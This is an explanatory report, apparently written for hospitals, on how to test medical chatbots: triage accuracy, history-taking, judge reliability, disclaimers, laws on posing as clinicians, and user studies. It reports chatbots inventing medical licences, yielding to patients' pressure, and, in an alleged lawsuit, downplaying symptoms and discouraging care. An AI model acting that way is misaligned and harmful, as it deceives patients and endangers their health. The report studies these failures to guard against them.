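In both scenarios that ChatGPT Health got wrong, the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, it identified the carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood as an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted the sign because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Health would make the same mistake with, say, early sepsis, but a hospital could test this.

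A relative's reassurance also changed some answers. In cases where two adjacent levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. Most shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range.

The most worrying result may be that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its crisis-line banner in response to suicidal thoughts. When a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts that included a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When the same message also included normal blood results, it appeared in none. Across seven scenarios, each with two versions, the banner appeared at least once in only 4 of the 14 versions. Because the banner is part of the product, testing the underlying model alone could not have revealed this problem.

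### Did the answer format cause the failures?

According to Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The objection has some merit, because the study's prompt required the system to answer with a single letter from A to D, rely only on the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

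*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five general models on an asthma case, 25 times each with a forced letter answer and 25 times each in free text. With the forced letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A test that requires a letter can therefore record a dangerous error for a model that would have told the patient to go to hospital if it could answer freely.

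This is a strong result about test design, but it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access. Their results with the original prompts were also mixed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 answers, despite having to choose a letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. So the wording of the case matters as well as the answer format. The original ketoacidosis prompts they used contained no laboratory results. ChatGPT Health had answered all 16 prompts of this kind correctly and made its five errors when laboratory results were included, according to the supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

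ChatGPT Health had to write a short explanation before choosing its letter, and in several of the asthma answers it wrote that the patient's condition did not appear immediately life-threatening. Even without the exam format, the five models in the replication chose the right level in only 70.1% of answers across 17 scenarios, compared with 63.6% when the format was used.

The January 2026 version of ChatGPT Health probably underestimated this kind of asthma attack, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies it misses in real life. OpenAI has presumably changed the product since. A hospital running its own test should let the assistant answer freely and ask questions, and have clinicians decide what level of care the answer recommends.

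### Two missed emergencies and 147 false alarms

Test sets contain far more emergencies than real life does, so their percentages don't directly show what would happen after launch. Suppose 1,000 patients talk to an assistant and 20 of them have an emergency. The assistant recognises 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly sends no alarm to 85% of everyone else (its specificity). Then

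$$\text{missed emergencies} = 20 \times 0.10 = 2,$$
$$\text{false alarms} = 980 \times 0.15 = 147.$$

The assistant tells 165 people to go to the emergency department, and 18 of them (11%) need to. It tells the other 835 that they don't need to go, and is wrong about 2 of them. The assistant can look fairly unimpressive or fairly impressive depending on which of these results its maker reports.

A missed emergency is usually much worse than a false alarm. A patient with a severe asthma attack who waits two days may die, whereas a patient who goes to hospital for nothing typically loses an evening and some money. But whether to make the assistant more cautious also depends on how many false alarms this adds for each miss it prevents. If the hospital makes it more cautious, sensitivity might rise to 95% and specificity fall to 70%. The assistant would miss 1 emergency and raise 294 false alarms.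 The change prevents one miss and adds 147 false alarms, so it is worth making if a miss is more than 147 times as bad as a false alarm.

That trade-off seems clearly worthwhile for a heart attack, but it isn't for a condition where a day's delay rarely matters. False alarms also hurt other patients, because 147 extra visitors lengthen the wait for everyone in the department, including those with real emergencies.

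A sensible pass mark sets a minimum sensitivity for a list of conditions where delay is dangerous, and a maximum rate of false alarms. The hospital should also distinguish between misses. "See a doctor tomorrow, but call an ambulance if you can't finish a sentence" is a less dangerous miss than "this should settle by itself", because it tells the patient when to get emergency help.

Running the same cases through the service patients use now gives a baseline for comparison. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British advice service. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, but the symptom checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness. The chatbots' results are encouraging, though five out of five is compatible with a true sensitivity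 as low as 55%.

### Tests that last a whole consultation

In all the tests described so far, the assistant received the relevant facts in writing at the start. In a real consultation, a patient with chest pain may not mention a recent long flight, and an assistant that never asks about it will give advice that would be reasonable for someone who had not flown. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as simulated patients, which reveal information only as the conversation proceeds.

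*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) generated 366 simulated patients from synthetic health records, with goals such as getting a diagnosis or discussing a medicine. Each patient had memories and changing emotions that influenced what it disclosed. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the medical model MedGemma, played the doctor in 7,097 conversations of up to 50 messages. LLM judges from the Gemini 2.5 family scored them on 105 dimensions, from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary).

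GPT-5 was among the best, but it averaged only roughly 3 out of 4, or 60% to 70% of the way up the scale, for core medical competence and for patient safety. All nine models did poorly on differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms and working out which to rule out. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were given deliberately plain instructions, so a carefully configured product could do better.

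*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with three medical models, on simulated patients built from the hospital records of 437 adults. Each model asked one question at a time, up to a limit, then summarised the case, gave a diagnosis and proposed treatment. An AI evaluator deducted points for specific failures.

GPT-5.5 asked polite, clear and relevant questions, scoring 4.99 out of 5 for its questioning skills, but it scored only 2.48 for covering the necessary information. It failed to ask properly about past medical history in 93% of consultations. Almost every model also failed to follow up on patients' uncertain answers in more than 90% of consultations. A good doctor would ask for more detail if a patient said, "I think I had something with my heart once."

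The medical models had no clear advantage. GPT-5.5 had the best weighted average, at 3.76, compared with 3.57 for HuatuoGPT-o1, 3.53 for Baichuan-M2 and 3.41 for MedGemma. HuatuoGPT-o1 had the lowest rate of missed past history, but it was still 62%.

Some of these omissions may come from the set-up. The records are from intensive care, whose patients have long, complicated histories, and a model with a limited number of questions has to leave something out. A hospital should test with its own kind of patients and the product's real limits before concluding that an assistant takes poor histories. But it should certainly run the test, because testing with complete written cases would have missed the problem.

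### Contaminated questions, easy patients and unreliable judges

A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Wu and colleagues trained MedGemma 1.5 on the public part of NOHARM to measure the effect. The model then scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the private cases. None of the systems they evaluated showed such a gap. The hospital can also guard against memorisation by writing some cases itself and never publishing them or sharing them with the maker. It should replace them occasionally, since a maker that learns which cases its product failed can fix the product's answers to those cases alone.

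Simulated patients are often too cooperative. Fajardo and colleagues criticised earlier ones for giving away key information too soon, and tried to make theirs more reticent. Even so, a language model playing a patient tends to write clearly and answer the question it was asked, while real patients misremember, change the subject and leave out embarrassing facts. Good results with simulated patients therefore probably overstate how well an assistant would do with real ones, and testing with people would correct for this.

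LLM judges are harder to assess because their quality varies widely with the task. In NOHARM, the judge's agreement with physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.80, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). But the physicians had already decided which actions were dangerous, so the judge only had to recognise whether the answer contained them. Judges do worse on vaguer tasks, as Doshi found with overconfident wording.

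The judge's instructions also affect its results. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to find "the smallest omission" that could cause even a very low level of harm. A judge with those instructions will find something missing from almost any answer, including a good doctor's. Running it on answers that clinicians consider excellent would show how many of its reported omissions to disregard.

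*IatroBench* used a Claude Opus model to produce its main scores, and Opus also had the lowest omission harm of the six models tested. That result may be accurate, but it could also be because the scoring model gives better scores to answers like its own. *IatroBench* also reports scores from Gemini Flash, which is the right precaution.

Keyword scoring avoids this bias but introduces worse ones. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations*, Zolfaghari (2026) scored answers to worried parents this way. Answers earned points for urgency if they included words like "emergency", "urgent" or "immediately", and Zolfaghari reported that none of the 900 answers did. Since the questions covered seizures and head injuries, and the models had been instructed to recommend emergency care when needed, a fault in the scoring seems more likely than 900 failures.

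A judge can be accurate overall and still miss many dangerous answers. If 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge approves 10 of those but grades everything else correctly, it agrees with clinicians 99% of the time while missing half of the dangerous answers. A random check of 50 answers would include only one dangerous answer on average, so it would probably not expose the problem. Clinicians should therefore grade every answer to an emergency case themselves and use the judge only for routine cases.

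## Checking tone, confidence and the impression of being a doctor

Most patients can't check an assistant's answer, so they judge it largely by how it sounds. This works tolerably well with human doctors, because a doctor who explains an illness clearly and without hesitation has usually seen it before, and one who doesn't know enough about it tends to slow down, look something up or refer the patient. A language model can write fluently, confidently and kindly whether or not it is right. The patient loses the usual warning signs, and is probably more likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds like a good doctor's than on the same answer in a list of search results.

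Suppose an assistant replies: "I see this in my patients all the time, and it's definitely a virus. I know how draining it is, and you're right that there's no need to bother your doctor." This reply combines a hint that a clinician wrote it, a diagnosis stated as certain, warmth, and agreement with what the patient already thought.

A test should score these four things separately, because each can occur without the others and they need different fixes. For example, the reply "That sounds miserable, but it could be a kidney infection and you need to be seen today" is warm and gives no false reassurance. An assistant that calls itself an AI in every message can still give in when a patient argues. A developer can remove phrases such as "my patients" with an instruction or a filter, but unjustified certainty may need further training to correct. Medical fine-tuning seems to have increased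 such certainty in at least one model.

### Whether laypeople can tell

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer. GPT-3, a general model from 2020, answered the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). The team then ran three experiments with about 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten answers from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

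In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, participants rated the answers without being told the source.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
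|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored higher than the doctors' on every row, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. The comparison between the two AI columns is more important. Physicians rated one set of AI answers much more accurate than the other, but trust in the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

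"Low accuracy" is a loose category, however. Each physician answered yes, maybe or no to whether an answer was accurate, and an answer with one yes and three maybes went into the low group, so some of these answers were probably vague rather than harmful. The doctors' answers were often hurried (one about taping fingers warns of compromised "circulaiton"), so part of the AI's advantage may come from tidier typing. The participants also only imagined being the patient. GPT-3 is very old, and current models make fewer errors, but they also write better, so a layperson probably has no better chance of spotting the errors that remain.

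Shekar and colleagues also found a bias among physicians. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness, while a second group who didn't know saw no significant difference. The groups contained different people, which may explain part of the gap between their ratings. A hospital that asks its clinicians to grade tone should still hide whether each answer came from AI or a doctor.

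### What happened to the disclaimers

Disclaimers are the usual protection against mistaking a model for a doctor, and models now write fewer of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 questions, drawn from common internet searches, to general models released between 2022 and 2025. It asked each question three times and searched the answers for disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

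The starting rate of 26.3% makes disclaimers look more protective than they were. It comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication, so a patient asking about a drug interaction in 2022 would almost never have seen one.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But the 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and about a quarter of its answers on mammograms and skin images. That alone would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%.

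Their count also excludes advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and got a very different result. In July 2025 they gave four general models 227 real patients' questions from online consultation sites, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in the earlier study, explicitly referred the patient in 89% of its answers. So the models had mostly stopped mentioning that they were AI, but they still advised patients to see a professional, which is arguably more useful.

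The trouble is that they told nearly everyone. The raters had judged 77 of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with, yet three of the four models answered most of these with an explicit referral as well. All four did use urgent wording more often for urgent cases. But a patient who has heard "see a doctor" about a rash and a sore toe may not notice that this time the sentence includes the word "immediately". (GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and its agreement with physicians was only moderate for some models.)

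Later figures vary widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study of questions about back pain, tested general models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers involving images. The jump from 1% to 83% probably reflects different questions and a different definition more than a change in the models. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which concerned the childhood illness Kawasaki disease, the share of Gemini 1.5's answers with a cautionary statement ranged from 20% to 77% depending on the style of the prompt.

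*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked whether disclaimers mark the riskier answers, using ten fictional eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often they were potentially harmful.

### What warmth is good for

A good manner is still useful in an assistant because it helps patients mention things that embarrass them or that they don't know are relevant. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Patients with Patience*, point out that a patient with lactose intolerance may have no answer to a broad question about which foods cause the pain, but can easily answer "Did you drink milk last night?" Their system adds prompts and a medical manual to general models such as DeepSeek-V3. It asks plain, sympathetic questions and gives each possible diagnosis a probability.

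The evidence that this helps patients is thin. Five laypeople read transcripts of 20 cases and judged the manner, and the patients in the system's conversations were simulated, so no real person disclosed anything. Zhu and colleagues also measure diagnostic confidence by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the system gives to disease $i$. Entropy falls as the system becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. A system that gave 98% to the wrong disease would score very well.

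In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) argue that tone and pacing affect safety, because the same instruction can lead one patient to follow through and another to disengage. They work for Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients. On a benchmark of supportive conversation, their main model won 78.7% of comparisons for empathy, against 41.1% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that its replies seem kinder, but it doesn't show that patients disclosed more or took their tablets. The design is still sensible, because more than thirty other models check the talking model on matters such as medication and whether to escalate, so it can be gentle without being solely responsible for accuracy.

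Catering to patients' preferences can also make an assistant's advice worse. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared imaginary chatbots. They often judged a chatbot by whether it talked like their own doctor. Several felt that a consultation without a prescription lacked value, and one called a chatbot that advised rest "too passive". Training a model on those preferences would make it prescribe more.

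Agreeing with the patient is the most dangerous way of pleasing them. Preference training can encourage it if the people judging the answers like to be agreed with. In the triage test of ChatGPT Health, a relative's reassurance shifted some recommendations. The Florida man's lawsuit against OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but later dropped this advice, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the claim that the disclaimers "faded" with prolonged use. These are allegations, and Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns GPT-4o, an older general model.

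### One answer, written three ways

Imagine a man who writes that his left calf has been sore and swollen since a nine-hour drive two days ago, and that he has probably pulled a muscle. An assistant that is too sure might answer:

> You've strained your calf. Rest it, use an ice pack, and it will settle within a week.

He would stay at home, and he would already have an explanation if the leg got worse, so he might wait the whole week. If he has a blood clot, part of it could break off and reach his lungs in that time.

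An assistant that hedges too much might answer:

> Calf pain has many possible causes, including strain, cramp, infection, a cyst and, in some cases, a blood clot. I am an AI and cannot diagnose you. You may wish to consult a healthcare professional if you are concerned.

The answer lists five possible causes, and the only one that needs action tonight comes last. The patient thinks the problem is muscular and isn't concerned, so he would probably do nothing, or mention it at his next appointment. Every sentence in the answer is true, and an automatic check for overconfidence would pass it.

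A calibrated answer, meaning one whose stated confidence matches the evidence, might be:

> This could be a strain, but swelling in one calf after a long journey can also mean a blood clot, and I can't tell which from here. Please get it examined today, even if it starts to feel better. If you become short of breath or get chest pain, call an ambulance.

He would probably get the leg examined that day, and he would know which symptoms mean he shouldn't wait. This answer is unsure about the cause but definite about what to do, because even a one-in-ten chance of a clot is a good reason for an examination. A developer who penalises every definite sentence would weaken the instruction to get examined as well as the diagnosis.

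### Rules against posing as a clinician

California has the most direct rules. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing restrictions on professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functions. It also prohibits any term, letters or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek an injunction.

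Signing a message "MD" would clearly break this rule, and "I see this in my patients" probably would too. Dr.APP, the name Zhu and colleagues gave their assistant, would at least need legal review. But the law covers words that imply a licence, and an answer can be calm, fluent and wrong without using any such words. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a later bill takes the broader position, based on the state's medical practice law, that AI may not practise medicine at all, which includes diagnosing and treating patients.

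Another California law, AB 3030, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to say so and to explain how to reach a human. Fox Rothschild (2024), a law firm, explains that the notice must come at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout a chat. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), the duty began on 1 January 2025 and doesn't apply to messages that a licensed human has read and reviewed. A hospital whose doctors approve AI drafts can therefore send them without a notice, and the patient will assume that the doctor wrote them.

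Other states have narrower rules. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni) describes an Oregon law that reserves nursing titles for humans, a Tennessee law against AI posing as a mental health professional, and a Texas requirement to disclose AI use in diagnosis or treatment. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. An assistant that moves from discussing a patient's insomnia to counselling them for depression could create a legal problem in those states. The CHATBOT Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals.

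On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to fictional characters. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, with about 45,500 user interactions. Athni reports that Emilie claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on an old law, the state's Medical Practice Act, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

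Character.AI replied, in a statement carried by KDNK (2026), that every chat has prominent disclaimers telling users to treat what characters say as fiction. If so, a user who asked Emilie about her licence would have seen a disclaimer and a licence number that contradicted each other. In June, Spotlight PA (2026) found chatbots on five other sites that claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences and supplied false numbers. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, adds that the reporter had tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots in all.

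These are entertainment products, and a company that runs one can argue that a user invented the character, but a hospital that names its assistant and writes its instructions could not make that argument.

Avoiding a title may not be enough either. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports on an overdose lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses. Doctronic, a prescription-renewal service that Utah began using in January 2026, markets itself as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that it doesn't practise medicine. Athni recounts that the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, partly because deciding on a refill requires clinical judgement.

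### Whether disclosure changes what patients do

In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants saw answers with a randomly assigned label attributing them to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor assisted by AI. They trusted accurate AI answers more when the label named a doctor than when it named AI (p = 0.013). For inaccurate AI answers, the label made no significant difference. If this holds generally, disclosing that advice comes from AI reduces trust in good advice without much changing trust in bad advice.

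In *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study, Todkar (2026) had 52 people read short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI with no disclaimer, or with one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's presentation had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. Some took a warning about AI's limits as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. However, the ratings can hardly have measured influence, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version.

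Both studies asked people how they felt and didn't observe what they did. Disclosure is still justified because patients have a right to know who is talking to them and the law often requires it. The FDA, too, doubts that a disclaimer makes specific advice less directive. A hospital should provide the notice but not count it as a safety measure in its risk assessment.

### A test of manner

Testers can begin by asking whether they are talking to a person, whether the assistant is a doctor, and what its licence number is. When 404 Media asked questions like these in 2025, most of the therapy chatbots it tried on Meta's AI Studio listed false credentials. Testers should also ask questions that only a human could answer literally, such as "How long have you been practising?" and "Would you give this to your own child?" They should ask both kinds of question at the start of a conversation, again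 after thirty messages, and after asking the assistant to play a doctor. If the product has both voice and text, they should test both.

In a good reply, the assistant says that it is an AI and explains how to reach a person. If it invents even one licence number, the launch should stop. Testers should also search ordinary transcripts for unprompted suggestions that the assistant is a doctor, including "in my experience", offers to examine the patient later, and sign-offs like ChatDoctor's.

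The hospital next tests whether pressure from the patient changes the assistant's advice. It writes pairs of conversations with identical medical facts. The patient is neutral in one version, and in the other insists that it's only heartburn, says that a brother who is a nurse agrees, or gets annoyed. Clinicians who don't know which version they are reading record the urgency of the final advice. The main result is the share of initially correct recommendations that became wrong without any new medical fact. If the assistant is initially right in 90 of 100 cases and switches to a wrong recommendation in 12 of those 90, the share is 13%.

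Some patients should push in the other direction, for example by demanding antibiotics for a cold. Some should also be right, such as a parent who corrects a child's weight and so ought to get a different dose. An assistant that never changes its answer would fail those cases. If the product's instructions ask for warmth, running the same pairs without that line will show whether it makes the assistant more likely to give way.

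The last part compares stated confidence with accuracy. Asking the model for a percentage is easy, but patients never see that number. A better method is to have laypeople read each answer and estimate how likely its main claim is to be true, while clinicians separately determine whether it is. Suppose 200 answers give these results:

| Wording | Answers | Readers' average estimate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
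| "This is" | 80 | 95% | 80% |
| "This is probably" | 70 | 75% | 70% |
| "This could be" | 50 | 40% | 50% |

A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share correct and $c_b$ is the readers' estimate. Here it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 10 percentage points. The first row deserves more attention than the average, because readers would have expected 4 of the 80 definite answers to be wrong and 16 were.

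A low average gap isn't enough. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and always sounds 60% sure has an average gap of zero, but its wording doesn't help a patient tell a good answer from a bad one. Clinicians should also score the recommended action separately from the diagnosis, so that the assistant in the calf example gets full marks for being unsure about the clot and certain about the examination.

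## Trying it with members of the public and then with patients

An assistant can do well in every test described so far and still be little help to the person using it. In those tests, researchers gave the assistant a written case or a simulated patient and graded what it wrote. A real person has to decide what to mention, read the answer, work out which part matters, and act on it.

Suppose people mention the decisive symptom 80% of the time, the assistant then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and people follow right advice 70% of the time. The chance that all three go well is

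$$0.80 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.53.$$

A perfect assistant would raise this only to 0.56. Benchmarks measure the middle number, so a developer who relies on them will keep working on the part with the least room for improvement.

### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models as medical assistants with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms. In one scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

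The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different general model with no medical fine-tuning: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

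The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
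| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models, and controls were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions.

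The study's best-known result, the fall from 95% to 34%, is for naming an illness, which patients don't strictly need to do. Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety, and the gap there was much smaller. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and participants using them in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. So even if every participant had passed on every symptom and followed the advice exactly, nearly half would have chosen the wrong level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

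### Where the information got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, 26 percentage points less often than when given the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in conversation, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, on their own initiative or in response to a question from the model, and nine never did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which encourage narrow answers.

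The models also made errors of their own. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most alarming case, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

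As for the loss after the conversation, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad ones. (Shorter lists also have fewer chances to include a relevant condition, which probably explains part of the fall. But the control group had to answer the same question.)

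The results for Command R+ show why choosing a model by its score alone is risky. Of the three models, it was the worst at naming conditions by itself and the best at naming them during conversations, yet the people who used it named the fewest relevant conditions at the end.

Testing the models on examination questions alone would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues took 236 MedQA examination questions on the same conditions and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

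They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human rate. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong, whereas real people varied much more. Simulated patients' performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well real people chose the level of care, and didn't predict how well real people named conditions. Later simulators, such as the one in *MEDPI*, are more elaborate, but a maker who relies on one should show that its results match those of real people.

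### Whether newer models would do better

All three models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues think newer or medically fine-tuned models would probably score higher on benchmarks, but they think it's unclear whether people using them would also do better.

There is reason to expect some improvement, because a model that asks good questions can recover symptoms the patient didn't think to mention, and a model that gives one clear instruction leaves the patient with fewer options to choose between. But newer models still took incomplete histories in *AIPatient Arena*. In NOHARM, physicians often left out good steps that the AI had suggested, and laypeople are unlikely to be better at recognising good advice.

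The participants were also not ill. They had a written description of their symptoms, which is more than a patient starts with, but no pain to describe and no fear to make them pay attention, so they may have stopped sooner than a worried parent would. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable as forecasts for patients, though these limitations affect the control group too.

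A hospital can repeat the experiment with its own product instead of arguing about whether the old result still applies. Participants earned £2.25 each, so the payments for the whole study came to roughly £3,000. The hospital would compare the assistant with its current website or phone line and record three things for every conversation:

- whether the participant gave the assistant the decisive facts
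- whether the assistant recommended the right level of care
- what the participant then decided to do

If participants often leave out information the assistant needs, the assistant needs to ask more questions. If they often ignore correct advice, the developer should change how the assistant presents it.

The number of people depends on the smallest improvement that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

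$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

participants. If 43% of people choose the right level of care with the current service and the hospital hopes for 53% with the assistant, that is about 390 per group.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also treats benchmarking as insufficient and adds clinical confirmation, which means checking the finished device with real or realistic patients. Innolitics lists the paper's five approaches in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The right-hand columns below apply them to a doctor assistant.

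| Approach | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation: run the device on inputs from past patients | How it handles real spelling, vagueness and mixtures of complaints | How the patient would have answered its questions |
| Shadow deployment: run it on live cases and hide its output | Whether it copes with today's patients, records and workload | Whether patients understand its advice or follow it |
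| Standardised patient interactions: trained actors play patients | Whether it takes a good history over a whole conversation, including in staged emergencies | How people who don't know which symptoms matter describe them |
| Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge its output on real cases | Whether its advice was acceptable by current standards | Harm that appears only after the clinicians have finished judging |
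| Prospective study: patients use it under a plan fixed in advance | What patients and doctors do, and, with long enough follow-up, what happens to them | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

In shadow deployment, as Arnold & Porter describe it, the device works in a live workflow without affecting care. This suits software that reads a scan, since the scan is the same whether or not anyone sees the output. It suits a conversation much less well, because the patient's answers depend on what the doctor asks. If the hidden assistant would have asked about a recent flight but the doctor asks about exercise, the patient talks about exercise, and the assistant has to continue from that answer. A hospital can use shadow deployment to compare the assistant's next message with the doctor's, but not to find out where the assistant's own conversation would have ended.

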